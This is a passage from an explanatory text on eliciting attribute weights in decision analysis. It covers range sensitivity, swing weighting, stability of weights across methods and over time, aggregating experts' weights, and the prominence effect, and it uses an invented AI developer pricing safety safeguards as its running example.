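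Widening all the ranges together can also shift preferences. *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect* (2005), by Yeung and Soman, studied choices between products that differed on one attribute that was easy to judge and one that was hard. When both ranges widened, preferences moved towards the product that was better on the easy attribute. Most people find dollars easier to judge than small yearly probabilities, so widening both ranges might favour cheaper packages over safer ones.

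### Monat's case for global scales

A *local scale* runs from the worst to the best of the options at hand, while a *global scale* runs between wider limits set independently of those options. Monat concludes from the experiments that analysts should stop asking people to adjust weights to local scales. He recommends global scales with ordinary importance weights, which people can keep when the options change.

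In his main example, a buyer choosing between three cars gives price an importance weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0 to 10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0 to 10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The Cavalier is only $200 cheaper than the Accord and is worse on everything else. On a local scale, its price scores 10 and the Accord's scores 0. On Monat's global scale, which runs from $20,000 to $12,000, the prices score 5.1 and 4.9 respectively. The totals out of 10 are as follows.

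| Scale and weights | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, weights not adjusted | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Local, price weight adjusted with an index of 0.62 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Local, weights fully adjusted | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Global, original weights | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

(Monat prints 0.3 for the unadjusted Accord, but his scores and weights give 3.0. His own table for the global scale also changes the weights and keeps performance and style on local scales, so the last row uses the original weights and puts all four attributes on global scales.)

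With unadjusted weights the Cavalier wins easily, and it still wins with an index of 0.62, Fischer's value for swing weighting. Monat takes this as a sign of how accurate people would need to be. But the two cars tie at an index of 0.63, so 0.62 is only just too low, and Fischer's trade-off results would be just enough to put the Accord ahead. The example is also extreme, because the price range shrinks by a factor of 40, from $8,000 to $200.

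The third row shows that local scales give the same ranking as global scales when the weights are correct, so the local scales aren't the cause of the error. The buyer's original weights and the global ranges imply that the Accord's advantages over the Cavalier are worth about $900, and any method that preserves this exchange rate will rank the Accord first.

Monat then tested the two approaches on people. In the car experiment, 42 students and university staff used both global scales with importance weights and local scales with swing weights. The Accord came first for all 42 under the global approach and for 41 under swing weighting. The methods differed more on second place. Swing weighting put the Cavalier above the Saturn for 6 people, although the Cavalier was only $100 cheaper and was slightly worse on fuel economy and style. The global approach did so for nobody. In the television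 experiment, swing weighting ranked one set above another that cost $9 more but was slightly better on sound quality and repair frequency for about 23% of participants, while the global approach did so for none. The two approaches hardly differed for electric guitars.

The weights behind these results are good evidence that people adjust too little for the range. The median swing weight on a $200 price range was 0.11 for the car buyers whose two rankings agreed and 0.33 for those whose rankings differed. The second group had given price a similar importance weight, 0.36, so they seem to have answered the swing question as if it were about price in general.

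The experiment gives less support to the proposed remedy. The average participant's global price range spanned about $13,000, so $100 changed the price score by less than 0.08 out of 10, while one point of style changed the style score by 1. The Cavalier could have overtaken the Saturn only if price had about 13 times the weight of style, even without counting fuel economy. The arithmetic nearly guaranteed the result that Monat considered correct. Nobody asked the participants whether they would pay the prices for style that their answers implied, and a buyer who would rather keep the $100 isn't making a mistake.

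Global scales also still depend on a range, but the problem is harder to see because each participant supplies the limits. Participants put the worst price for a family car anywhere from $22,000 to $60,000, and the best from $10,000 to $22,000. Suppose two buyers give price and style the same importance weights, but one has a price range of $10,000 and the other $40,000. The second buyer's answers then imply that each point of style is worth four times as much money as the first's do. This is correct only if both had exactly these ranges in mind when they judged importance. Monat believes that people have such ranges in mind, at least subconsciously, but he presents this as a hypothesis for future work. Von Nitzsch and Weber had found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights for stated ranges. Monat replies that they didn't ask people for the global limits.

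Monat is more persuasive on why people resist changing their weights. Some decision analysts argue that safety becomes unimportant in choosing a bridge design once every design far exceeds the safety standard. Monat answers that safety is still vitally important to the person deciding, and that only the small differences in safety have stopped mattering. For the same reason, an AI expert might refuse to give safety a weight of 0.05, even if all the packages have nearly the same risk. An analyst could avoid the disagreement by asking her about the small difference in risk without using the word "importance". Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that change of wording in 1978.

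### Do swing weights on a global scale correct for range twice?

Monat advises against combining global scales with swing weights, because both seem to correct for the range. In the additive model they don't. Let p be the value of one dollar and R the length of the cost range. The swing from one end to the other is worth p × R, and a cost difference of Δ changes the score by Δ / R. The contribution to the total is

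(p × R) × (Δ / R) = p × Δ

Scoring divides by the length of the range, and the swing weight multiplies by it once, so the range cancels out whether it is local or global.

| Cost range | Points for the full swing | Share of the range that Package P uses | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $30M (local) | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| $0 to $60M | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| $0 to $120M | 100 | 25% | 25 |

With importance weights, the score is still divided by R, but nothing in the question ensures that the weight scales with R. The calculation is right only if the expert happens to think of the same range as the analyst. A real double correction would occur if the expert gave 100 points to a swing of $120M and the analyst then doubled her answer because the range had doubled.

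Analysts can therefore take the stable limits that Monat recommends and ask for swing weights between them. João and Carlos Bana e Costa and their colleagues did something similar in 2008, when they built models for a Portuguese electricity transmission company to evaluate bids. They fixed two reference levels on each attribute, "neutral" and "good", and scored them 0 and 100, though bids could score below 0 or above 100. Pape's personnel study similarly used swings from average to the top 10%. Payroll would get a high importance rating because it is highly relevant to any company, but improving the decisions behind it is worth little because most Western organisations already run it well enough.

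For the developer, the neutral levels could be a 2.0% yearly risk, $30M of compute cost and a 4-week delay, and the good levels a 1.0% risk with no cost or delay. At the expert's exchange rates, the swings from neutral to good on risk, cost and delay are worth 67, 25 and 17 points. On a scale where neutral is 0 and good is 1, the new $120M package scores −3 on cost, which takes 75 points off its total. All the other scores and weights stay the same.

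The method still relies on the value function outside the two reference levels. If the function is linear only up to $60M, a score of −3 understates how bad the $120M package would be. The reference levels also have to be far enough apart for people to judge the swing.

### Setting the ranges for AI safeguards

The analyst can defensibly set the ends of a range at the worst and best options on the list, the limits of what the developer would accept, the highest and lowest levels anybody expects, or limits set by law. A short range makes it more plausible that the value functions are linear and that the attributes are preferentially independent, but a new option is more likely to fall outside it. A long range is less likely to need changing, but the expert may have to judge outcomes she can't picture.

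Choosing the limits of a range is hardest at the worst end of a safety scale. Monat asked participants how they had chosen their limits for televisions and guitars. Those who knew a product well nearly always relied on experience, while those unfamiliar with it relied on imagination in 21 of 30 responses. A developer's staff have paid compute bills, but nobody has experienced the worst harm an AI system could plausibly cause.

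Suppose two engineers each give equal weight to saving $60M and to preventing the worst plausible incident. One imagines an incident that harms 10,000 people, and the other imagines one that harms a million. With linear value functions, the first engineer's weights imply $6,000 for each person spared, and the second's imply $60. The second engineer appears to care a hundred times less about each victim, although she may be the more worried of the two. Using her weights would make a safeguard against smaller incidents look far less worthwhile.

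Costs can fall quickly, as the compute overhead of Anthropic's classifiers did within a year. If the developer's most expensive option drops from $60M to $6M and the analyst shortens the range to match, the expert should cut the cost swing's score from 50 points to 5. The table shows the effect of smaller adjustments, using Fischer's index values again.

| Range Sensitivity Index | Points for the $6M cost swing | Exchange rate |
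|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (direct importance) | 45 | $9M per point of risk |
| 0.62 (swing weighting) | 22 | $18M |
| 0.78 (best trade-off result) | 15 | $27M |
| 1 (full adjustment) | 5 | $80M |

Errors that seemed moderate when the range doubled become large when it shrinks to a tenth. With an index of 0.78, the expert lowers the score by 35 points instead of the required 45, which leaves it at 15 when it should be 5. A safeguard that costs $3M and lowers yearly risk by 0.1 points is worth $8M at her own exchange rate. At any of the three lower rates it is worth less than $3M, so the developer would reject it because cheaper safeguards had lowered the dollar value of safety in the model.

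The analyst can avoid this by calculating the new weights instead of asking her to adjust. If each weight is reported with its range, as in "0.25 for cutting compute cost from $60M to $0", anyone can recover the exchange rate and apply the rule. The old answers and value functions are enough when a range becomes shorter. When it becomes longer, the expert has never valued the added part, so the analyst also has to ask, "How much worse would the second $60M be than the first?" The cost swing gets 100 points if she says it would be equally bad, and 150 if she says twice as bad.

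## How stable are the weights across methods, over time and between experts?

Even with the ranges fixed, the expert in the invented example priced a percentage point of yearly risk at $80M when she rated swings, $100M when she adjusted the risk and $75M when she adjusted the cost. She might give a different price next month, and a colleague might reject all of them.

Weights can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another. Sayles, Smith and Jeffrey (2020), in *Customer priorities for water and wastewater services*, compared three ways of eliciting customers' priorities. Results varied little within each method but differed significantly between some methods. A developer that used only one method could easily mistake consistent answers for settled preferences. Answers can also be consistent because an expert writes the same numbers, such as 100, 50 and 50, out of habit.

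### The nuclear waste experiment

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight attributes for evaluating nuclear waste sites in the United States. The participants used swing weighting, the trade-off method, pricing out and a ratio method similar to SMART.

The study compared the methods on three tests. Internal consistency meant that a person's rankings agreed with their numbers. For example, someone who ranks the cost swing above the delay swing should not give trade-off answers that give delay more weight. Convergent validity meant that different methods gave similar weights. External validity meant that the weights resembled those that managers at the US Department of Energy had given.

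The trade-off method had the worst internal consistency. The ratio method and swing weighting were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other, but both had problems with external validity. Pricing out agreed least with the other methods but came closest to the managers' weights. Borcherding and colleagues therefore recommended that analysts use the trade-off method interactively, to help people resolve their inconsistencies, and combine it with pricing out.

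The recommendation depends on how much the managers' weights should count. The managers had their own responsibilities, and members of the public could reasonably have had different preferences. The recommendation also depends on how the managers gave their weights. If their analysts had asked for answers in dollars, pricing out could have matched those answers partly because it also uses dollars.

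The 1991 study measured agreement between methods with correlations, which Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen show can mislead. The weights 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03 correlate almost perfectly with 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. If these were weights on safety, cost and delay in the invented example, the first set would give an exchange rate of $104M per percentage point and the second $44M.

### Five methods on the internet

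Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, mostly students, compare three jobs or careers relevant to their own lives. Each participant chose two to five attributes, such as salary, and weighted them in random order with direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and a version of the analytic hierarchy process. All five methods put the same option first for 69% of participants and gave the same full ranking for 56%.

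These figures probably overstate how well the weights agreed. A job that is best on nearly everything wins with almost any weights. Participants also ranked the swings only once, before using any method, and the later questions relied on that ranking. SMARTER, which uses only the ranking, produced the same top job as swing weighting for 77% of participants, compared with 81% for the trade-off method, which requires much more information.

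The next table shows the average ratio between the two most important weights. Each of the four groups of participants used a different version of the analytic hierarchy process, so most methods have four averages. The last column applies the ratios to the invented example, assuming safety is most important and cost is second.

| Method | Average ratio of first weight to second | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
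| Swing weighting | 1.23 to 1.45 | $49M to $58M |
| Direct rating | 1.31 to 1.62 | $52M to $65M |
| Trade-off method | 1.36 to 1.56 | $54M to $62M |
| SMART | 1.46 to 1.83 | $58M to $73M |
| Analytic hierarchy process, balanced scale | 2.17 to 2.44 | $87M to $98M |
| Analytic hierarchy process, 1-to-9 scale | 3.76 to 3.93 | $150M to $157M |

The last two rows differ mainly because of how the analyst translates words into numbers. On the 1-to-9 scale, "slightly more important" means three times as important, while on the balanced scale it means one and a half times. Participants used most of the verbal descriptions about equally often on both scales, which suggests that they paid little attention to the numbers. An expert who called the safety swing slightly more important than the cost swing would price a percentage point at $120M on the 1-to-9 scale and $60M on the balanced scale.

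### Round numbers

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences between methods to the small set of numbers that people choose from. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, compared with 44% in SMART. Some of them may have meant only to rank the swings.

When two options are close, rounding the weights can decide which one scores higher. Package P ties with the baseline when cost and delay are each worth 48 points. If an expert uses only multiples of ten, the package loses by 1.7 points when she gives them 50 each and wins by 6.7 when she gives them 40 each, so she can't express the view that the options are about equally good.

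The numbers people use also limit how far apart two weights can be. Only 4% of participants went above 100 in SMART, and only 2% went below 10 in swing weighting, so hardly anyone gave one attribute more than ten times the weight of another. This may have been reasonable for job attributes they had chosen themselves. But an expert who considers preventing a catastrophe 50 times as valuable as an earlier release would have to give the delay swing 2 points, which few people seem willing to do.

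The ratio between the largest and smallest weights also grew with the number of attributes, from 2.3 for two attributes to 3.5 for five in swing weighting. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute this to people moving down a fixed series of numbers as the list gets longer. This is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the largest and smallest of five weights will usually be further apart than two weights, even if everyone answers perfectly.

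Answers to the trade-off method, which doesn't ask for points, were often inconsistent. Average inconsistency rose from 0.15 for three attributes to 0.29 for five, on a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (the worst possible). Only 36 of 373 participants were perfectly consistent, and all 36 valued every attribute equally. Another 35 adjusted an attribute all the way to its worst level, which implies that the attribute they were comparing it with has no value. In the invented example, that would mean accepting a $60M bill without any reduction in risk. Some of these participants probably misunderstood the question, since several people said they wanted examples, especially for the trade-offs.

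### Comparing weights with choices

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between described options rather than stating weights, and researchers use a statistical model to infer how much each attribute contributed to their choices.

In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (2024), Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues gave both tasks to 307 people with lung cancer in Italy and Belgium. Survival was the most important treatment attribute under both methods, but the overall rankings differed significantly. Agreement between each patient's two rankings was moderate, with a weighted kappa between 0.53 and 0.55. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. More than 65% of patients found each task easy, so the disagreement doesn't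 seem to come mainly from confusion.

The weights from the choice experiment were more spread out than those from swing weighting. This difference is weaker evidence about patients than the disagreement in rankings, because Veldwijk and colleagues calculated the swing weights with the rank-order centroid formula, which fixes the spread in advance.

In *A configuration-based recommender system for supporting e-commerce decisions*, Scholz, Dorner and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 153 students to test whether weights could predict people's preferences. They assigned each student to one of four methods for weighting six attributes of digital cameras. One was a configurator they invented, which infers weights from the features people select while putting together a camera. Another was conjoint analysis, for which students ranked twelve hypothetical cameras. All the students then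 ranked seven real cameras.

| Method | Average weight on photo resolution | Average weight on price | Correlation of predicted and actual rankings | Average predicted rank of the favourite camera | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | 30% | 10% | 0.57 | 2.2 | 261 seconds |
| Swing weighting | 33% | 8% | 0.49 | 2.6 | 350 seconds |
| Conjoint analysis | 20% | 11% | 0.25 | 3.8 | 383 seconds |
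| Trade-off method | 16% | 17% | 0.12 | 3.9 | 519 seconds |

Random guessing would give the favourite camera an average rank of 4, so the trade-off weights were almost useless for finding it. Across the six attributes, the average trade-off and swing weights had a correlation of only 0.01. Different students used each method, so this correlation compares group averages and does not show how one person's weights would change between methods. Still, the difference in the average weight for photo resolution was more than four times its standard error, and because the students were assigned to methods at random, it is unlikely that one group just cared more about resolution.

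This poor result conflicts with the internet experiment, in which the trade-off method and swing weighting gave similar ratios. One reason may be that each job seeker used both methods and could carry numbers over from one to the other. Another may be that trade-off weights depend on the value functions. Scholz and colleagues used the same standard curve for everyone, adjusted only for the level each student wanted, and a wrong curve could have distorted the trade-off weights more than the other weights. The students also had to make 15 trade-offs without an analyst to point out contradictions, which is nearly the opposite of what Borcherding and colleagues recommended.

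### Asking the same people again

In *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley and Doyle (2001) tested three rating formats by asking the same people the same questions on two occasions. The formats differ mainly in their starting point. The researchers then used both sets of weights to choose between simulated options. The two sets led to the same choice 91% of the time when people started by giving the most important attribute 100, 87% when they rated each attribute from 0 to 100 without a fixed starting point, and 75% when they started by giving the least important attribute 10.

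Starting from 100 resembles swing weighting and starting from 10 resembles SMART, although these participants rated attributes instead of swings. A developer that started from 10 might therefore make a different choice about one time in four just because it asked on another day. But the retest doesn't show that starting from 100 gives more accurate weights, because people can repeat a biased answer reliably. The anchoring experiments suggest that starting from 100 pushes weights too close together.

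Swing weights on unfamiliar attributes can be much less stable. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions* asked 220 people twice about nine dimensions of health and wellbeing. Only 93 (42%) ranked the same dimension first both times, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Only 36% had a significant positive correlation between their two rankings. However, with nine items a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so many of the others may have been moderately consistent.

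The study also reports *intraclass correlations*, which measure how much of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people rather than changes within each person. For the swing weights, the correlations were poor on five dimensions and moderate on four.

Committees that assess medical treatments were somewhat more consistent. In *Bridging health technology assessment (HTA) with multicriteria decision analyses (MCDA)*, members of a Canadian committee evaluated the painkiller tramadol twice. The intraclass correlation for their weights was 0.683, and the average value they gave the drug was 0.44 both times. *Combining multicriteria decision analysis, ethics and health technology assessment* describes a similar panel that assessed growth hormone, with a correlation of 0.578 for the weights and 0.681 for the scores. About half of that panel's 120 weights stayed the same,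 39% moved by one point on a scale from 1 to 5, and 10% moved by two.

The growth hormone figures exclude one expert as an outlier. Including that expert lowers the correlation for the overall value from 0.656 to 0.371. A retest should detect experts whose answers change completely, so the lower figure deserves as much attention as the higher one.

Changing ratings by one point on a short scale can also change the exchange rate a lot. If the AI expert first rated the safety swing 5 and the cost swing 2, and later rated them 4 and 3, her exchange rate would fall from $100M to $53M per percentage point.

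Decisions have sometimes been more stable than weights. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, repeatedly asked stakeholders to weight objectives for a Swiss wastewater system. The weights changed over time with both methods, though less with swing weighting than with a hybrid of SMART and swing. Even so, a decentralised system, which was an unconventional option, ranked first or second among six options in 92% of the surveys and interviews. Stakeholders always gave more weight to protecting the environment and having a system that works well than to cutting costs.

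*Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector* (Kuller, Beutler and Lienert, 2023) followed three public decisions through workshops held several months apart. The 100 stakeholders ranked their objectives in 200 questionnaires. Their rankings often changed, but the best and worst options did not. Package P's position would be more sensitive to such changes, because it is almost tied with the baseline at the expert's original weights.

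### Error or a change of mind?

An expert who raises her price from $80M to $100M may have learned something, or she may have no clear way to choose between the two figures. One simple model treats each answer as the sum of her current preference and a random error. If the size of the error stays the same and errors are independent of each other and of real changes, then

variance of the difference between two answers = variance from real change + 2 × variance of the error

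Retesting experts on a second occasion measures only the total difference between their answers, so it can't separate real change from error. The analyst can estimate the error by asking the same question twice in one sitting, before anyone has had time to change their mind. Suppose that experts' answers typically differ by 20% within a sitting and by 30% after six months. The real change is then typically √(30² − 20²), or about 22%. This estimate is probably too high, because people remember their earlier answers within a sitting, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

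Surveying people a third time helps distinguish random error from drifting preferences, because only drift should make their answers differ more as time passes. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, surveyed the same people three times over two years. The amounts people stated directly remained stable, but the amounts inferred from their choices changed significantly. People can hardly have changed their minds in only one format, so at least part of the change must come from the choice task or the model used to analyse it.

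A real change in experts' weights should also have a cause. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026), a study of COVID-19 vaccine preferences in nine countries, argues that analysts should consider whether important outside events would have led people to answer differently at another time. If a serious AI incident occurred between two surveys and most experts then gave more weight to safety, averaging the old and new answers would be a mistake, because the old answers would describe preferences those experts no longer held.

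A change in the group average is harder to interpret when the group's membership also changes. In the workshops that Kuller and colleagues studied, both individual and group preferences shifted. But each process had three to five workshops and the average stakeholder filled in only two questionnaires, so some of the group shift could reflect changes in who attended.

An intraclass correlation can be low even when people's answers changed little. If all the experts at a developer have nearly the same exchange rate, even small errors are large relative to the differences between experts, which makes the correlation low. An analyst who reports a retest should therefore also report how far the typical expert's price moved in dollars.

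### Experts need the same ranges

Before comparing two experts' weights, an analyst has to make sure that the weights refer to the same swings. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on safety, cost and delay with a cost range of $60M express the same preferences as weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with a cost range of $120M. Two experts who gave these weights would seem to disagree about safety even though their preferences were the same.

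Averaging their weights creates a preference that neither expert has. The averages are 0.45, 0.325 and 0.225, which give an exchange rate of $55M per percentage point on the shorter cost range and $111M on the longer one. The analyst can avoid this by first converting each expert's weights into exchange rates or recalculating them for a common range.

The experts should also use the same value functions, or the analyst should record how they differ. Two experts can give the whole risk swing the same weight and still value Package P very differently if one has a linear value function and the other thinks the first half-point of risk reduction matters most.

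### What an average can hide

Even when experts use identical ranges, the average of their weights may not represent any of them. Suppose four security engineers and four product managers at the developer weight the attributes as follows.

| | Safety | Compute cost | Delay | Exchange rate | Package P against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each security engineer | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | $187M per point | +0.155 |
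| Each product manager | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | $34M per point | −0.172 |
| Average weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $80M per point | −0.008 |

The average weights match those of the expert in the original example, who was nearly indifferent to Package P, but every engineer clearly wants the package and every manager clearly opposes it. Reporting only the average would suggest that the choice hardly matters to anyone.

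The average also depends on what the analyst averages, and this choice can change whether the developer adopts Package P. The mean of the eight exchange rates is $110M per percentage point, not $80M. Everyone values a week's delay at $5M. With that value, the package is worth $16M more than it costs at $110M per percentage point, and $2M less than it costs at $80M.

Wide disagreement also occurs in real data. In the camera experiment, the students' swing weights on photosensitivity averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Pöyhönen's objection to drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages applies to any such average, so analysts should show the individual weights alongside it.

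### Which disagreements matter?

*Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis* (Pape, 2020) distinguishes two ways for a group to reach a single answer. The group can aggregate its members' answers, giving each a share of influence, or seek consensus through discussion. Aggregation is quick, but members learn little from one another. Discussion takes time, so a group should focus on the disagreements that could change the decision.

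The *value of agreement* measures how much resolving one disagreement would help. The analyst records the range of answers for each disputed quantity, predicts the answer the group would settle on, and counts the options that would then no longer need discussion. Pape developed the measure mainly for disagreements about how well options perform and then extended it to weights.

In the invented example, suppose the developer is also considering a smaller package, Q, which would cut yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.8%, for $5M and without a delay. Staff value a percentage point of risk reduction at between $40M and $160M, and avoiding a week's delay at between $2M and $8M. Everyone therefore values Q at $8M or more, which exceeds its cost, so the group can reject the baseline without resolving any disagreement.

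That leaves Package P, which removes a further 0.4 points of risk but costs $25M more than Package Q and takes four weeks longer. Write r for the price of a percentage point and d for the price of a week, both in millions of dollars. The advantage of P over Q is

0.4r − 25 − 4d

Across the whole range of answers, this could be anything from −$41M to +$31M. If the group priced a week's delay at $5M, the range would still be −$29M to +$19M, which doesn't settle the choice. If it priced a percentage point of risk at $80M, Package Q would be better by $1M to $25M at any price for delay. The group should therefore discuss the price of risk first, and may not need to discuss delay at all.

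The plan depends on predicting where the group will settle. If the group settled on $100M per percentage point, it would still have to discuss delay. One prediction formula that Pape uses gives more influence to people whose views are close to those of others, which matches what experiments on small groups have found. But for two opposed groups of equal size, the formula predicts agreement exactly halfway between them, at a position nobody holds.

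Showing people a prediction can also make it come true. At a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, Pape found that participants who had seen the median of their individual scores adopted it for 31 of 35 options. They may have considered it a fair compromise or anchored on it. A developer that wants to know whether its engineers and managers really agree should ask for their reasons before showing them an average.

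### Noise or a preference formed by the question?

Analysts interpret unstable weights in two main ways, which lead to different predictions. On one view, the expert has a settled exchange rate and reports it with random error. On the other, she has no exchange rate until asked, and then forms one from whatever the question brings to mind.

| Situation | Settled preference with noise | Preference formed by the question |
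|---|---|---|
| Repeating one question | Answers scatter around her true price | Answers may be close together, because the same question suggests the same price |
| Changing the method | Differences have no consistent direction | Wording, ranges and response scales push answers in predictable directions |
| Averaging many answers | All methods approach the same price | Each method approaches its own price |

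A comparison of correlations can test the first view. If two methods measure the same settled preference and their errors are independent, the correlation between them should be about

√(r_A × r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the retest correlations of the two methods. With retest correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the methods should correlate at about 0.63. If the actual correlation is 0.2, random error can't explain the gap.

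Several findings suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Fischer's participants adjusted their weights too little for the attribute range, and the choice of reference attribute shifted weights in a consistent direction. Random errors would not produce either pattern. In the 1991 study, the weights from pricing out disagreed with those from every other method but came closest to the managers' weights, which random weights would have done only by luck.

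These findings don't prove that the questions created the preferences, because an expert may know roughly what she would pay and still report it badly if she uses round numbers or misunderstands a scale. The analyst can check by showing her the prices her answers imply. She probably had a price in mind if she corrects both $75M and $100M to $90M, but probably not if she accepts whichever figure she sees.

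People also seem to have some preferences before they answer. Lung cancer patients put survival first under both methods, and high-ranking objectives were relatively stable in the workshops Kuller and colleagues studied. Swing weights predicted camera rankings moderately well. An expert could likewise be sure she prefers a large reduction in risk to a slightly earlier release without having a definite price for either.

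According to Hoeffler and Ariely, most researchers hold a middle view, in which people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop more stable ones with experience. AI experts have much more experience with compute bills than with severe incidents. If this view is right, their answers about compute should be more stable than their answers about risk. Asking about risk more often would then help only if they learned something in between.

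Stable answers after practice would not show that experts had discovered a price they already held. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* points out that preferences can change over time whether people discover them or construct them. To test which is happening, an analyst could randomly assign experts to begin with questions that they answer either in dollars or in percentage points of risk, then give both groups the same practice with both kinds of question. The two groups should end up with similar average prices if experts are discovering settled prices, but the kind of question they began with should still affect their prices if they are constructing them. Kuller and colleagues found some convergence among stakeholders who attended several workshops, but this fits either account because people who share a workshop can influence one another.

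## Why do people resist trading safety against money?

The form of a question matters a great deal when one of the attributes is safety. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, told people that traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year in Israel and described two programmes for reducing that number. Some participants chose between the programmes. Others saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good.

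| | Expected casualties a year | Yearly cost | Favoured by those who chose | Favoured by those who filled in a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55M | 67% | 4% |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12M | 33% | 96% |

Someone who says that Programme X would be as good as Programme Y if X cost $40M should prefer Y at X's actual cost of $55M. By this reasoning, only 4% of those who filled in a cost favoured X. X costs $43M more than Y and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per additional casualty prevented. Most people who chose between the programmes acted as if preventing a casualty was worth more than that, while nearly everyone who filled in a cost implied that it was worth less.

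### The prominence effect

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed that people who have to choose tend to pick the option that is better on the more important attribute, because that choice is easy to justify and doesn't require them to decide how much better is enough. People who instead fill in a number to make the options equally attractive have to make that calculation, so they give the less important attribute more weight. This difference is called the *prominence effect*, and it also occurs when safety isn't involved. In a hiring problem, 65% of people chose a production engineer with better technical knowledge over one who was better with people, but when people filled in a number instead, only 34% of answers favoured that candidate.

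Scale compatibility may explain part of the gap in the road safety problem, since answering in dollars would also lead people to favour the cheaper programme. An analyst could separate the two effects by asking people to fill in the number of casualties instead. Scale compatibility would then lead people to favour the safer programme, but the prominence effect would still make them favour it less than they do when choosing between the programmes.

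The AI developer could get two different prices for safety from the same expert. When she adjusted the cost, she said that lowering yearly risk from 2.0% to 1.4% was worth $45M, or $75M per percentage point, so she should reject that reduction at $60M. But if the analyst offers her a choice between "1.4% risk, $60M" and "2.0% risk, $0", she may pick the safer release because she would find the other one hard to defend. FITradeoff relies on such choices, so its results would then imply that she values a percentage point at more than $100M. A discrete choice experiment could raise the estimated price of safety in the same way, while pricing out could lower it.

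Neither price is automatically correct. A choice resembles the decision that the developer's executives will eventually make and have to justify to others. But if a person always picks the safer option, her choices don't show how much extra cost she would accept. The analyst can repeat the choice at $20M, $40M, $60M and so on until she switches, then compare the cost at that point with the figure she gave when adjusting the cost.

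### Paying for a larger reduction in risk

People who do state a price often give nearly the same one for a small improvement as for a large one, a pattern economists call *scope insensitivity*. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) argues that such judgements often reflect how important the good seems, regardless of its quantity.

Suppose an expert would pay $40M to remove half a percentage point of yearly risk and $45M to remove a full point. A developer that asked her about two half-point safeguards separately would value them at $80M in total, but if it asked about both together it would value them at $45M. The second safeguard can reasonably be worth somewhat less than the first, because paying for the first leaves less money for the second. But this can hardly explain a $35M gap for a company that could easily afford both.

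Economists usually summarise people's answers about risks of death as the *value of a statistical life*, the total amount a group would pay for a reduction in risk large enough to prevent one expected death among them. If 1,000 people would each pay $5,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, the value is $5M. This doesn't mean any of them would accept $5M in exchange for certain death.

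In *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, a 2026 working paper from the University of Warsaw, Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues tested how survey design affects this figure. They asked 1,299 people in Poland to choose between imaginary drugs that would prevent 1, 2 or 4 deaths from cardiovascular disease per 1,000 people over ten years. Each participant saw yearly costs from one of three randomly assigned ranges. The table uses the study's formula to convert its values of a statistical life back into yearly payments.

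| Range of yearly costs | Payment for one further death prevented per 1,000 | Payment for three further deaths prevented | Value of a statistical life, from one | Value of a statistical life, from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 300 złoty | 102 | 229 | 1.02M | 0.76M |
| 100 to 600 złoty | 91 | 229 | 0.91M | 0.76M |
| 200 to 1,200 złoty | 113 | 257 | 1.13M | 0.86M |

Preventing three times as many deaths raised the payment by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5, so the payment did more than "barely grow", and none of the three shortfalls from a threefold increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. But the comparison starts from a drug that already prevents one death, which leaves out the step where people were least sensitive. In the model for the cheapest range, the average preference score was 4.45 for a drug that prevented one death and 9.17 for one that prevented four. The score therefore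 about doubled when the benefit quadrupled, and in the most expensive range it rose by a factor of only 1.7. Insensitivity doesn't explain all of this, since every drug also eliminated hospital stays for cardiovascular events.

The cost ranges had less effect. Quadrupling all the costs raised the average value of a statistical life by about 12%, and the largest difference between any two ranges was about 25%. If people had judged each cost only by its position in the range, the value would have quadrupled. None of these differences was statistically significant either, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for the most expensive range runs from 0.67M to 1.72M złoty.

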